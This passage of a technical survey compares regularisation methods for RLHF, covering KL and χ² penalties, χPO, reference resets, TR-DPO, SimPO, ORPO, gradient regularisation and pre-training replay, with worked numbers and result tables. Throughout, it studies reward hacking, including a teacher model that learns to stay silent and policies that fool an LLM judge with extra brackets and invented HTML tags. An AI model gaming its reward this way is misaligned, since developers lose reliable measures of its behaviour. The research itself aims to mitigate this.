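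With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several silent turns, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policies in 84.7% of comparisons, and to those of the 20-nat policies in 88.7%.

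The total KL over a conversation is a better guide to how much the behaviour can change than the KL per token. A budget of 20 nats sounds strict when stated as less than 0.08 nats per token. But when the researchers made the conversations longer and kept the total budget fixed, the KL per token fell, while silence stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat budget and became more frequent under the 20-nat one.

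The theory makes strong assumptions. Its ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis, which no real model does, and a trained network might rule out odd behaviour that the ideal imitator has to allow for. The argument also supposes that near-maximal reward is harmful and that a simple program can achieve it. Silence in the experiment was simple for reasons other than maximising the reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test this step. They also had no record of real teachers to compare with. They reason that a distance of 10 nats would correspond to roughly one conversation in 22,000, and they guess, plausibly, that real teachers would ignore a student so persistently even less often than that.

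The experiment does show, without relying on the ideal imitator, that a language model will continue a strange pattern once it is in the context, and that a policy can increase its KL divergence to start the pattern and then add little more by following it. Testing the reference model does not fully protect developers either, since ordinary tests reveal little about answers it gives once in 22,000 conversations.

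Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one hypothesis gives actions A and B 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator gives A 60% and B 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, the imitator never overstates an action's probability, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but only if its members disagree wherever the data support more than one prediction.

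### Where the data are thin

Even if developers fully trust the reference model, the reward model only approximates human preferences and may misjudge rare answers, because its training data contains few or none of them.

Suppose a policy gives half its probability to an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million, and otherwise answers as the reference model does. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5), or about 6.2 nats. Choosing the best of about 1,360 answers gives the same KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues routinely used best-of-n at that distance.

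The two policies differ greatly in how many times more probable their answers are than under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this ratio is about 680 for best-of-n and 250,000 for the other policy. Call this average C. It is a measure of coverage, and it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the reference model's answers, its average error over the policy's answers is at most

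ε × √C.

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.6 for best-of-n and 50 for the other policy. The second limit is attainable. A reward model that overrates the one-in-a-million answer by 100 units, and makes no other mistakes, has an average squared error of 0.01. If a policy gives this answer half the time, the model overestimates its reward by 50 units on average. The KL divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm of 500,000 is only 13.

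### The χ² penalty

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is C − 1, so a penalty on it limits the ratio directly. In the three-answer example, the reference model gave A 70%, B 29% and C 1%. The proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 4, and the true rewards 0, 1 and −1. With a penalty of β/2 times the χ² divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by

1 + (r − 0.33)/β,

where r is the answer's proxy reward and 0.33 is the reference model's average. If this is negative for some answer, the policy drops that answer, and a larger number takes the place of 0.33 so that the remaining probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1, that number is about 0.87. These are the results, with two KL-penalised policies for comparison:

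| Penalty | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| KL, β = 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| χ², β = 1 | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| χ², β = 0.33 | 0% | 88% | 12% | 1.36 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| χ², β = 0.1 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 1.97 | 0.35 | 1.70 |
| χ², β = 0.05 | 0% | 39% | 61% | 2.84 | −0.23 | 2.64 |

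No KL penalty could raise the true reward above about 0.32, but a χ² penalty raises it to 0.76. The resulting policy is further from the reference model in KL than the KL-penalised policy at β = 1, which has a true reward of 0.12. The χ² penalty does better because it penalises a fixed increase in probability more for a rare answer like C than for a common one like B. But it only delays the decline in true reward, and reward hacking still occurs at β = 0.05.

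Huang and colleagues' χPO builds this idea into DPO. A pure χ² penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, and it is then impossible to work back from the policy to the rewards, as DPO does. Huang and colleagues therefore combine the χ² penalty with the usual KL penalty. With t for an answer's ratio π/π_ref, the margin changes from β(ln t_w − ln t_l) to

m = β × [(t_w + ln t_w) − (t_l + ln t_l)],

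which takes one line of code. They also clip the margin, so that training can't push a pair apart indefinitely.

Suppose β = 0.1 and fitting the labels requires a margin of 2. If the rejected answer keeps its reference probability, DPO must make the preferred answer e²⁰, or about 485 million, times more likely, while χPO needs to make it only about 18 times more likely. But if the preferred answer keeps its reference probability, the rejected answer's log-probability must fall by 20 nats in DPO and about 19 in χPO. The χ² term therefore discourages the policy from adopting rare answers but does little to stop it from losing answers it used to give.

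If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal χPO policy can make an answer at most 1 + R/β times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21 for χPO and about 485 million for the KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with n preference pairs and a well-chosen β, χPO's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's average ratio. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst ratio among all possible policies. They also prove that no algorithm can match χPO's guarantee if people's preferences don't come from a single underlying reward, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

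The guarantee is weak for policies at the KL distances that reinforcement learning often reaches. C is always at least exp(KL), so at 10 nats it is at least 22,000, and the bound is useful only if n is much larger than that. A comparison policy therefore has to stay within about ln n nats. Aouad and colleagues arrived at a similar rule in a different way.

The proof also assumes that no policy the training could choose gives an extreme ratio to any answer, including answers missing from the data. Clipping the margin enforces this only for pairs in the data. The earlier policy, which moved 10% of its probability to an unseen answer without changing its DPO loss, would leave its χPO loss unchanged too. In practice, something about how the network generalises has to rule out such policies.

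The experiment used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with a baseline. These are the win rates, averaged over three seeds:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
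| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more tolerant of a small β and of long training. Its best result, however, was within the margin of error of DPO's best, and at β = 0.05 it too declined by the fourth pass. The same β also means a stricter penalty in χPO than in DPO, and χPO's policies did stay closer to the reference model. Huang and colleagues tried no β above 0.05, so the table doesn't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have made DPO equally stable.

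### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) arrives at the χ² penalty from a different starting point. It defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the reference model's answers. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference model's. In the three-answer example, r is 0.57, so even a fairly high correlation doesn't prevent reward hacking.

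Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The true reward is therefore certain to improve if g is larger than √((1 − r²) χ²), which is 0.82 × √χ² for r = 0.57. The KL-penalised policy meets this condition at β = 2, where g is 0.49 and the threshold is 0.45. It doesn't meet it at β = 1, where g is 1.94 and the threshold is 2.15, and its true reward fell below the reference model's.

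Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for the worst case among all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. To see what that worst case is, scale both rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then r times the proxy reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part contributes r × g to the policy's gain. The remainder is unknown, and in the worst case it is lowest exactly where the policy has moved for reasons other than the proxy reward. The gain in true reward is therefore at least

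r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The new bound is never lower than the earlier one, because it is the exact worst case. But both become positive at the same point, when g exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²). They therefore guarantee improvement for the same policies, though the new bound guarantees a larger improvement.

Both bounds require a value for r. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample of answers with known true rewards. This estimate is least reliable where it matters most, because a sample can miss the rare answers on which the proxy and true rewards differ. In the three-answer example, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing C. If it does, the estimated correlation would be 1, since the two rewards agree on A and B, and the penalty would disappear.

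In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on language models, the choice between a KL and a χ² penalty made only a small difference. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference model's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the χ² penalty to 16.94. Results varied more between seeds with KL (0.27) than with χ² (0.07), and χ² worked over a wider range of strengths. Each penalty's score is from the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer wouldn't know which strength that was.

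They found larger differences in tasks with many steps, where they could also penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changed its individual actions but eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With either divergence, penalising changes in the actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalising changes in the situations reduced the loss by about a third. The two penalties are the same when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, but they could differ when it uses tools or holds a long conversation.

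For language models, the worst-case method scored slightly lower than the ordinary χ² penalty on the true reward, at 16.32 against 16.51, with the reference model at 15.97. That small loss would be reasonable in exchange for protection against other possible true rewards, but it is doubtful that the method provides this protection. The reference policy's worst-case score is 0 by construction, yet in all four simulated environments, the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with their method had negative worst-case scores at every r. These scores were better than the χ² penalty's in most cases, but leaving the reference policy untrained would have been better than using either method. A perfect optimiser would never fall below the reference policy's worst-case score, so the training or the estimate of χ² must have failed. Results also depended heavily on r. In a small game about watering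 tomatoes, where the reference policy earned 5.96, training with r = 0.4 earned 8.24 and training with r = 0.7 earned 0.16.

### What a stricter penalty gives up

The χ² penalty depends on how rare an answer is, not on whether its reward is wrong. If the reward model were right that answer C has a reward of 4, the expected reward would be 3.72 for the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.5, but only 1.36 for the χ² policy at β = 0.33. The χ² penalty would need a β of about 0.03 to give C the same 91% probability as the KL-penalised policy does, and a β that small would offer little protection if the score were wrong.

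The limit on ratios has the same effect in χPO. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, an answer that the reference model gives one time in 10,000 can reach a probability of at most 0.2%, however good it is. This matters most when training is meant to teach the model something it rarely does.

In the counterexample to DPO with an SFT term, the safe answer S has a reward of 0.5, and the data don't show which of two rare answers is the good one. If training picks the wrong one, the KL-penalised policy earns about 0.02, while the optimal χPO policy gives S 99% of the time and earns 0.50. If training picks the right one, the KL-penalised policy earns 0.98 and χPO still earns 0.50. If training is equally likely to pick either one, χPO's stricter penalty makes the reward in this example more reliable but no higher on average.

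More data can relax the trade-off. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the best β is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of preference pairs, so with a hundred times as many pairs, a rare answer could become about ten times as likely as it could before.

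## Moving, weakening or removing the reference

A χ² penalty constrains the policy more strongly to the reference model, but other methods weaken this constraint. Some replace the reference with a newer copy during training, some add a second reference, and others use no reference.

### How a fixed reference limits learning

Suppose a reference model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.2, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. It solves the problem about 1.5% of the time, and further training on the same objective can't raise that rate.

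*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit, which comes from PPO. PPO restricts how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, and the KL penalty holds the policy near the initial model. As the current policy moves away from the initial model, fewer policies are close to both the current policy and the initial model.

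Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, add that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy almost stops changing. Their problem may have come partly from the estimator. They set β to 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 nats would lower the reward by only 0.01. But they put the K3 estimate in the loss, and if the policy gives a token a hundred-thousandth of its reference probability, K3's weight is about −100,000, which is still −10 after multiplication by β.

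### Resetting the reference

A reference reset works as follows:

1. Train the policy with a KL penalty towards the SFT model.
2. After a fixed number of steps, or when progress stalls, copy the policy's parameters into the reference model.
3. Continue training. The KL divergence starts again from zero, and the penalty now measures distance from the copy.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In the example above, a second round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by another e⁵, so the policy is right 69% of the time. A third round raises this to 99.7%.

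A weaker penalty would have done the same. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The second round uses this policy as its reference and multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/(β/k)),

which is the optimum of a single run with weight β/k. In the earlier example with a harmless, a good and an overrated answer, one round at β = 2 gives a true reward of 0.32. Two rounds give 0.12 and four give −0.85. By this argument, resets should lead to as much reward hacking as a smaller β.

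Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found otherwise in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and had a gold reward model compare the results with reference summaries. The fixed and reset versions of GRPO both used a KL penalty, and TR-DPO is a version of DPO with resets. These are the win rates:

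| Model | Before training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they tried six fixed values of β between 0.03 and 0.08, and none matched the resets. They also compared a run at β = 0.06 with a run at β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps. The formula predicts that the two should meet after about five rounds. At step 1,200 their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

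Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to changes late in each round. After the proxy reward stopped rising, the gradient kept shrinking, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. The reset then kept the next round close to this region, where the reward model was more reliable. Lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds should lead to the same optima, but it keeps the initial model as the reference. This schedule beat a fixed β but not the resets.

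The choice of estimator could also explain part of the result. Ackermann and colleagues put the KL estimate in the loss and used the software library TRL, where the standard estimate is K3. With K3 in the loss, the optimum has a different formula, and k rounds at β are no longer equivalent to one run at β/k. In the three-answer example, a single run at β = 2 with K3 in the loss gives the overrated answer 46% of the time, for a true reward of −0.27, while five rounds at β = 10 give it 9% of the time, for a true reward of 0.29. With a correctly implemented penalty, both would give it 6% of the time. Repeating the comparison with K1 in the reward would show how much of the advantage remains.

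Liu, Diao and colleagues used resets to keep a long run going. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with rewards that a program could check. When they extended the first of eight successive runs, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. They then reset both the reference model and the optimiser, which stores running averages of past gradients, and the scores began to improve again.

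Over all eight runs, average accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required tags. The team also reset the optimiser and changed the training data, the reward and the length limit along the way, so these gains don't show how much the new reference models contributed.

### Resets for DPO, and resets back towards the start

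TR-DPO ("trust region" DPO) applies the same idea to DPO. DPO's updates weaken as the margin grows. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) suggest that if the preferred answers lose probability early in training, the loss soon becomes too flat to reverse the decline. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every margin to 0 and returns the updates to full strength.

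A hard update makes this copy every τ steps. A soft update happens after every step and blends the two models' parameters:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

The best values of α in the tests on dialogue and summaries were 0.5 to 0.6. At α = 0.6, the reference model is on average only two thirds of a step behind the policy, so the margins never grow large. The reference then hardly limits how far the policy can move in total, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit it instead.

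In a small simulated problem, DPO raised the probability of answers outside the data, while both forms of TR-DPO lowered it and made the preferred answers more likely. It isn't obvious that restoring the push should help, since it also pushes the rejected answers down harder. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, TR-DPO moved further from the SFT model than DPO did, and GPT-4 scored TR-DPO's answers higher than DPO's at the same KL divergence.

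The comparisons on general chat also favour TR-DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-Base 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% after DPO, 27.3% after TR-DPO with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from another paper whose set-up they had copied, so small differences in training may have contributed to the gap. Their results on summaries were mixed. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, hard updates won 49.4% of comparisons with DPO and lost 41.0%, while soft updates won 40.0% and lost 47.8%. Ackermann and colleagues found no consistent benefit either. In the table above, TR-DPO is within two points of DPO for every model.

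Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023, *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*) moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. It keeps a moving average of the policy's parameters during training. At each reset, this average becomes the new policy, and the initial model becomes the new average. Since the average lags behind the policy, the reset undoes some of the recent movement but keeps part of what the policy has learned, and the policy then recovers its reward quickly.

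The Elastic Reset paper plots reward against drift from the initial model, because a method can always gain reward by drifting further. Elastic Reset achieved higher reward with less drift than the other methods on a small translation task and when training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. The paper also uses it to train a technical question-answering chatbot from LLaMA-7B.

### Penalties towards more than one model

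Instead of switching from one reference to the next, He and colleagues penalise distance from two models at once. With π₀ for the initial model and π_t for the current policy at step t, their penalty on the new policy π is

β × [α KL(π, π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π, π_t)].

This α sets the balance between the two models and is unrelated to the α in TR-DPO. Both divergences average over the new policy's answers, so they combine into a single KL divergence, apart from a constant. The combined reference is proportional to π₀(y)^α × π_t(y)^(1−α), a weighted geometric mean of the two models, so it changes with the policy but still depends on the initial model.

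If every step reached its optimum, the process would settle on a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α π(y)^(1−α) exp(r(y)/β), and hence π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(αβ)).

This is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with weight αβ. As with resets, a smaller β could have reached the same final optimum, so any advantage must come from the path that training takes. Unlike repeated resets, this method has a final optimum short of always choosing the highest reward, as long as α is above 0.

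He and colleagues first added the second penalty to PPO. On prompts asking for help, the trained model's answers beat the initial model's in 88.4% of comparisons, up from 80.9% with standard PPO. They then replaced reinforcement learning with a weighted form of SFT, which they call dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). The policy samples several answers to each prompt and trains on all of them. Each answer's weight is

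(π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α × exp(A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average for that prompt. The first factor favours answers that have become less likely than they were at the start, and the second favours good ones. The weight has a maximum of 20, so that no single answer dominates.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained with DAR beat its initial version in 92.4% of comparisons, averaged over summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. He et al. also report that DAR achieved higher reward at lower KL divergence than other methods. This comparison is less convincing because they measured DAR's divergence from the moving reference but the other methods' divergence from the initial model.

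They also varied α while holding β at 0.05. Smaller values of α gave higher rewards and longer answers. At α = 0, with no penalty for moving away from the initial model, the policy wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never ended. This suggests that even a weak penalty can help against reward hacking.

The same mathematics applies to several reference models. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove that a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties has the same optimum as one penalty towards the weighted geometric mean of the references. They hope this will let a policy draw on the strengths of different models, but a geometric mean suits that purpose poorly. For example, if one model gives a correct but specialised answer 20% of the time and another gives it 0.001% of the time, the combined reference gives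 it about 0.16% of the time, assuming equal weights and treating all other answers as one. A plain average would give it 10% of the time. The combined reference mainly keeps answers that are plausible under every model, which is useful for caution.

### Losses without a reference model

SimPO keeps DPO's comparison of two answers but removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define an answer's reward as β times its average log-probability per token. If d is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, the loss is

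ln(1 + exp(−(d − γ))),

where γ is a target margin. Under DPO, the answer with the higher implicit reward can still be the less likely one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that SimPO avoids this mismatch, since its reward follows the probabilities that the model uses when it writes.

SimPO has no reference model, so β no longer controls how far the policy moves from one. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred answer reaches the target margin when its average log-probability is 0.5 nats per token higher than the rejected answer's, or 100 nats higher in total if both answers have 200 tokens. The loss keeps falling beyond that margin, so the target doesn't stop the gap from growing.

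ORPO does without a reference model for a different reason. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, so there is no finished SFT model to stay close to. Let p be the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token. As *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, the loss is

−ln p(w) + λ ln(1 + exp(−h)),

where h = ln[p(w)/(1 − p(w))] − ln[p(l)/(1 − p(l))]. The first term is SFT on the preferred answer, and the second compares the odds of the two answers. Suppose p is 0.6 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.41, but the difference in their log-odds is 0.81. The odds therefore reach a given separation with a smaller change in probability. Hong and colleagues argue that a loss based on the ratio would suppress rejected answers too strongly while the model is still learning the task.

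*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites a study that found the reference model necessary, because without it the policy gave answers extreme probabilities and its text degenerated. SimPO and ORPO show that not every loss needs a reference model, but both contain some substitute for it. SimPO averages over tokens, so an answer can't gain reward through its length alone, and ORPO's SFT term directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. These substitutes don't always work equally well, and SimPO did far worse than ORPO in Li's main comparison of losses.

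Leaving out the reference model also saves memory during training. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can use as little memory if developers compute the reference model's probabilities beforehand.

### Training without a KL penalty

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, to let the model move further from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, both released in 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot kept the penalty for Kimi K2, released the same year, to make training more stable.

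Four other projects argued against the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to diverge from its starting point. Liu, Diao and colleagues reply that this mostly applies to base models, which have had no SFT. Their own model could already write coherent reasoning, so diverging risked more harm. Without a penalty, the variety of its answers fell sharply early in training, which left GRPO little to learn from because it compares different answers to the same prompt. A penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did a looser limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability. The final training used both.

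Training on checkable answers can still make a model less accurate on some questions. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics without any penalty and sorted the test questions into five groups by how often the original model had got that kind right. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. These changes are small, but accuracy also fell in the three groups in between.

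### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that doesn't involve a reference model. Their idea is that reward hacking often leads to sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy makes the reward drop steeply. They argue in three steps:

1. At a sharp peak, small changes in the model's parameters change the proxy reward a lot, and so do small changes in its answers.
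2. If the true reward is similar for similar answers, a proxy that scores two similar answers very differently must be wrong about them.
3. The more often the policy produces such pairs, the less accurate the proxy is on the policy's own answers.

The third step has a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers never differ by more than a, and the proxy's scores for them differ by more than K in a share P of the pairs that the policy produces. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

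2 × (σ(K) − σ(a))² × P.

For a = 0.1, K = 2 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025. This error is modest compared with the 0.69 loss from blind guessing, but it grows in proportion to P.

To steer training away from sharp peaks, they penalise the squared length of the gradient. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty has its effect on the way up, where a sharp peak has steeper sides. Each update works as follows:

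1. Compute the gradient g of the ordinary training loss from a batch of scored answers.
2. Move the parameters temporarily to φ + εg, where φ stands for the current parameters and ε is small (0.001 in the experiments).
3. Compute the gradient g′ there, using the same answers.
4. Return to φ and update with g + γ(g′ − g)/ε in place of g.

The fraction measures how fast the gradient changes along its own direction, and γ (not SimPO's target margin) sets the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, computing the second gradient raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but this was small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

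The proof assumes that the policy's outputs are continuous, with normally distributed noise. Text is discrete, and the argument also needs a measure of how similar two answers are, so the evidence for language models is mainly experimental.

In the first of these, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and later judged the trained models' answers to prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. These are the win rates against reference answers:

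| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times at 1.5 billion parameters, including SFT and the reward model, the win rate for the KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. That spread is larger than most of the differences between methods. In the repetition with the most accurate reward model, resets had a higher win rate (42.4%) than gradient regularisation (40.2%). At 3 billion parameters, the researchers tried only two strengths of the KL penalty. Resets did not beat an ordinary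 KL penalty at two of the three sizes, so their large advantage on summaries doesn't seem to be general.

The second experiment used mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from a small language model acting as judge, which saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test questions:

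| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the rule gave the reward, leaving out the KL penalty did no harm at 1.5 billion parameters and helped at 0.5 billion, which is consistent with some developers' decision to drop it. When the judge gave the reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than it started. Policies without a penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Whether developers can safely omit the penalty therefore depends heavily on the reward. The gap between gradient regularisation and the KL penalty is less certain, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't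 tune the strength of either for these tasks.

They also warn that the method could favour a region where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. The method might then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. They saw no such case, but a reward model consistently biased towards agreement could plausibly create one, because it would give high scores to many different wordings of the same flattering answer.

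### Evidence on retained knowledge

A reset can make forgetting harder to correct. If the policy has lost some of its French by the time of the reset, the new reference model has lost it too, and the penalty then holds the policy near its weakened state. Few of the experiments would have detected such a loss:

| Method | Evidence on abilities outside the training task |
|---|---|
| Reference resets | None from Ackermann and colleagues, or from Liu, Diao and colleagues, who tested only the kinds of task they trained on |
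| TR-DPO | Gorbatovski and colleagues ran MixEval, a mixture of other benchmarks, but base their case on chat and summaries |
| Elastic Reset | Noukhovitch and colleagues measured drift and report a smaller alignment tax for the chatbot |
| Two reference models | None in He and colleagues' main experiments, which measured rewards, win rates and chat scores |
| Several reference models | None, since Aminian and colleagues' analysis is theoretical |
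| SimPO | More forgetting than on-policy methods in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry task |
| ORPO | None in Li's comparison of losses, which scored only mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning without KL | Little forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments |
| Gradient regularisation | None |

The results for reinforcement learning without KL are the most encouraging, but they come from training with checkable answers. None of these experiments shows what a policy would forget if trained on a learned reward without a reference model.

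## Replaying data, averaging weights and restricting updates

A KL penalty protects a model's other abilities only indirectly, so developers also use more direct methods. They can keep training the model on older data, average its weights with those of an earlier copy, or block updates that would damage old skills. They can also leave the weights unchanged and choose among the model's answers.

### Replaying pre-training text

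The best-documented early attempt at this was InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained one version with PPO and a KL penalty, and another, PPO-ptx, that also kept learning from GPT-3's pre-training text. These are the scores of the models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
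| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered all the performance lost on SQuAD and about three quarters of that lost on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It did less well without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so SFT seems to have caused most of the decline. The comparison is only approximate, because PPO started from a different SFT model, which was trained for fewer epochs and partly on pre-training text.

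With J for the KL-penalised objective, PPO-ptx maximises

J(π) + γ × (average of ln π(x) over pre-training texts x).

For each minibatch, the software computes the PPO gradient and the pre-training gradient, multiplies the pre-training gradient by γ = 27.8, and adds the two before updating the model. It uses eight pre-training examples for every answer the policy generates.

Maximising the new term is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the pre-training text to the policy, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. The term therefore penalises the policy for assigning low probability to things that occur in that text. The usual penalty, a reverse KL divergence on customers' prompts, largely fails to penalise this.

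Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with the KL penalty alone. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and the original GPT-3 as the reference, they raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The reward dropped sharply and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, whereas a γ of 20 or more restored them. The KL penalty was still necessary with pre-training text in the mix. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained at β = 0 and β = 2, and the best value was between 0.01 and 0.02.

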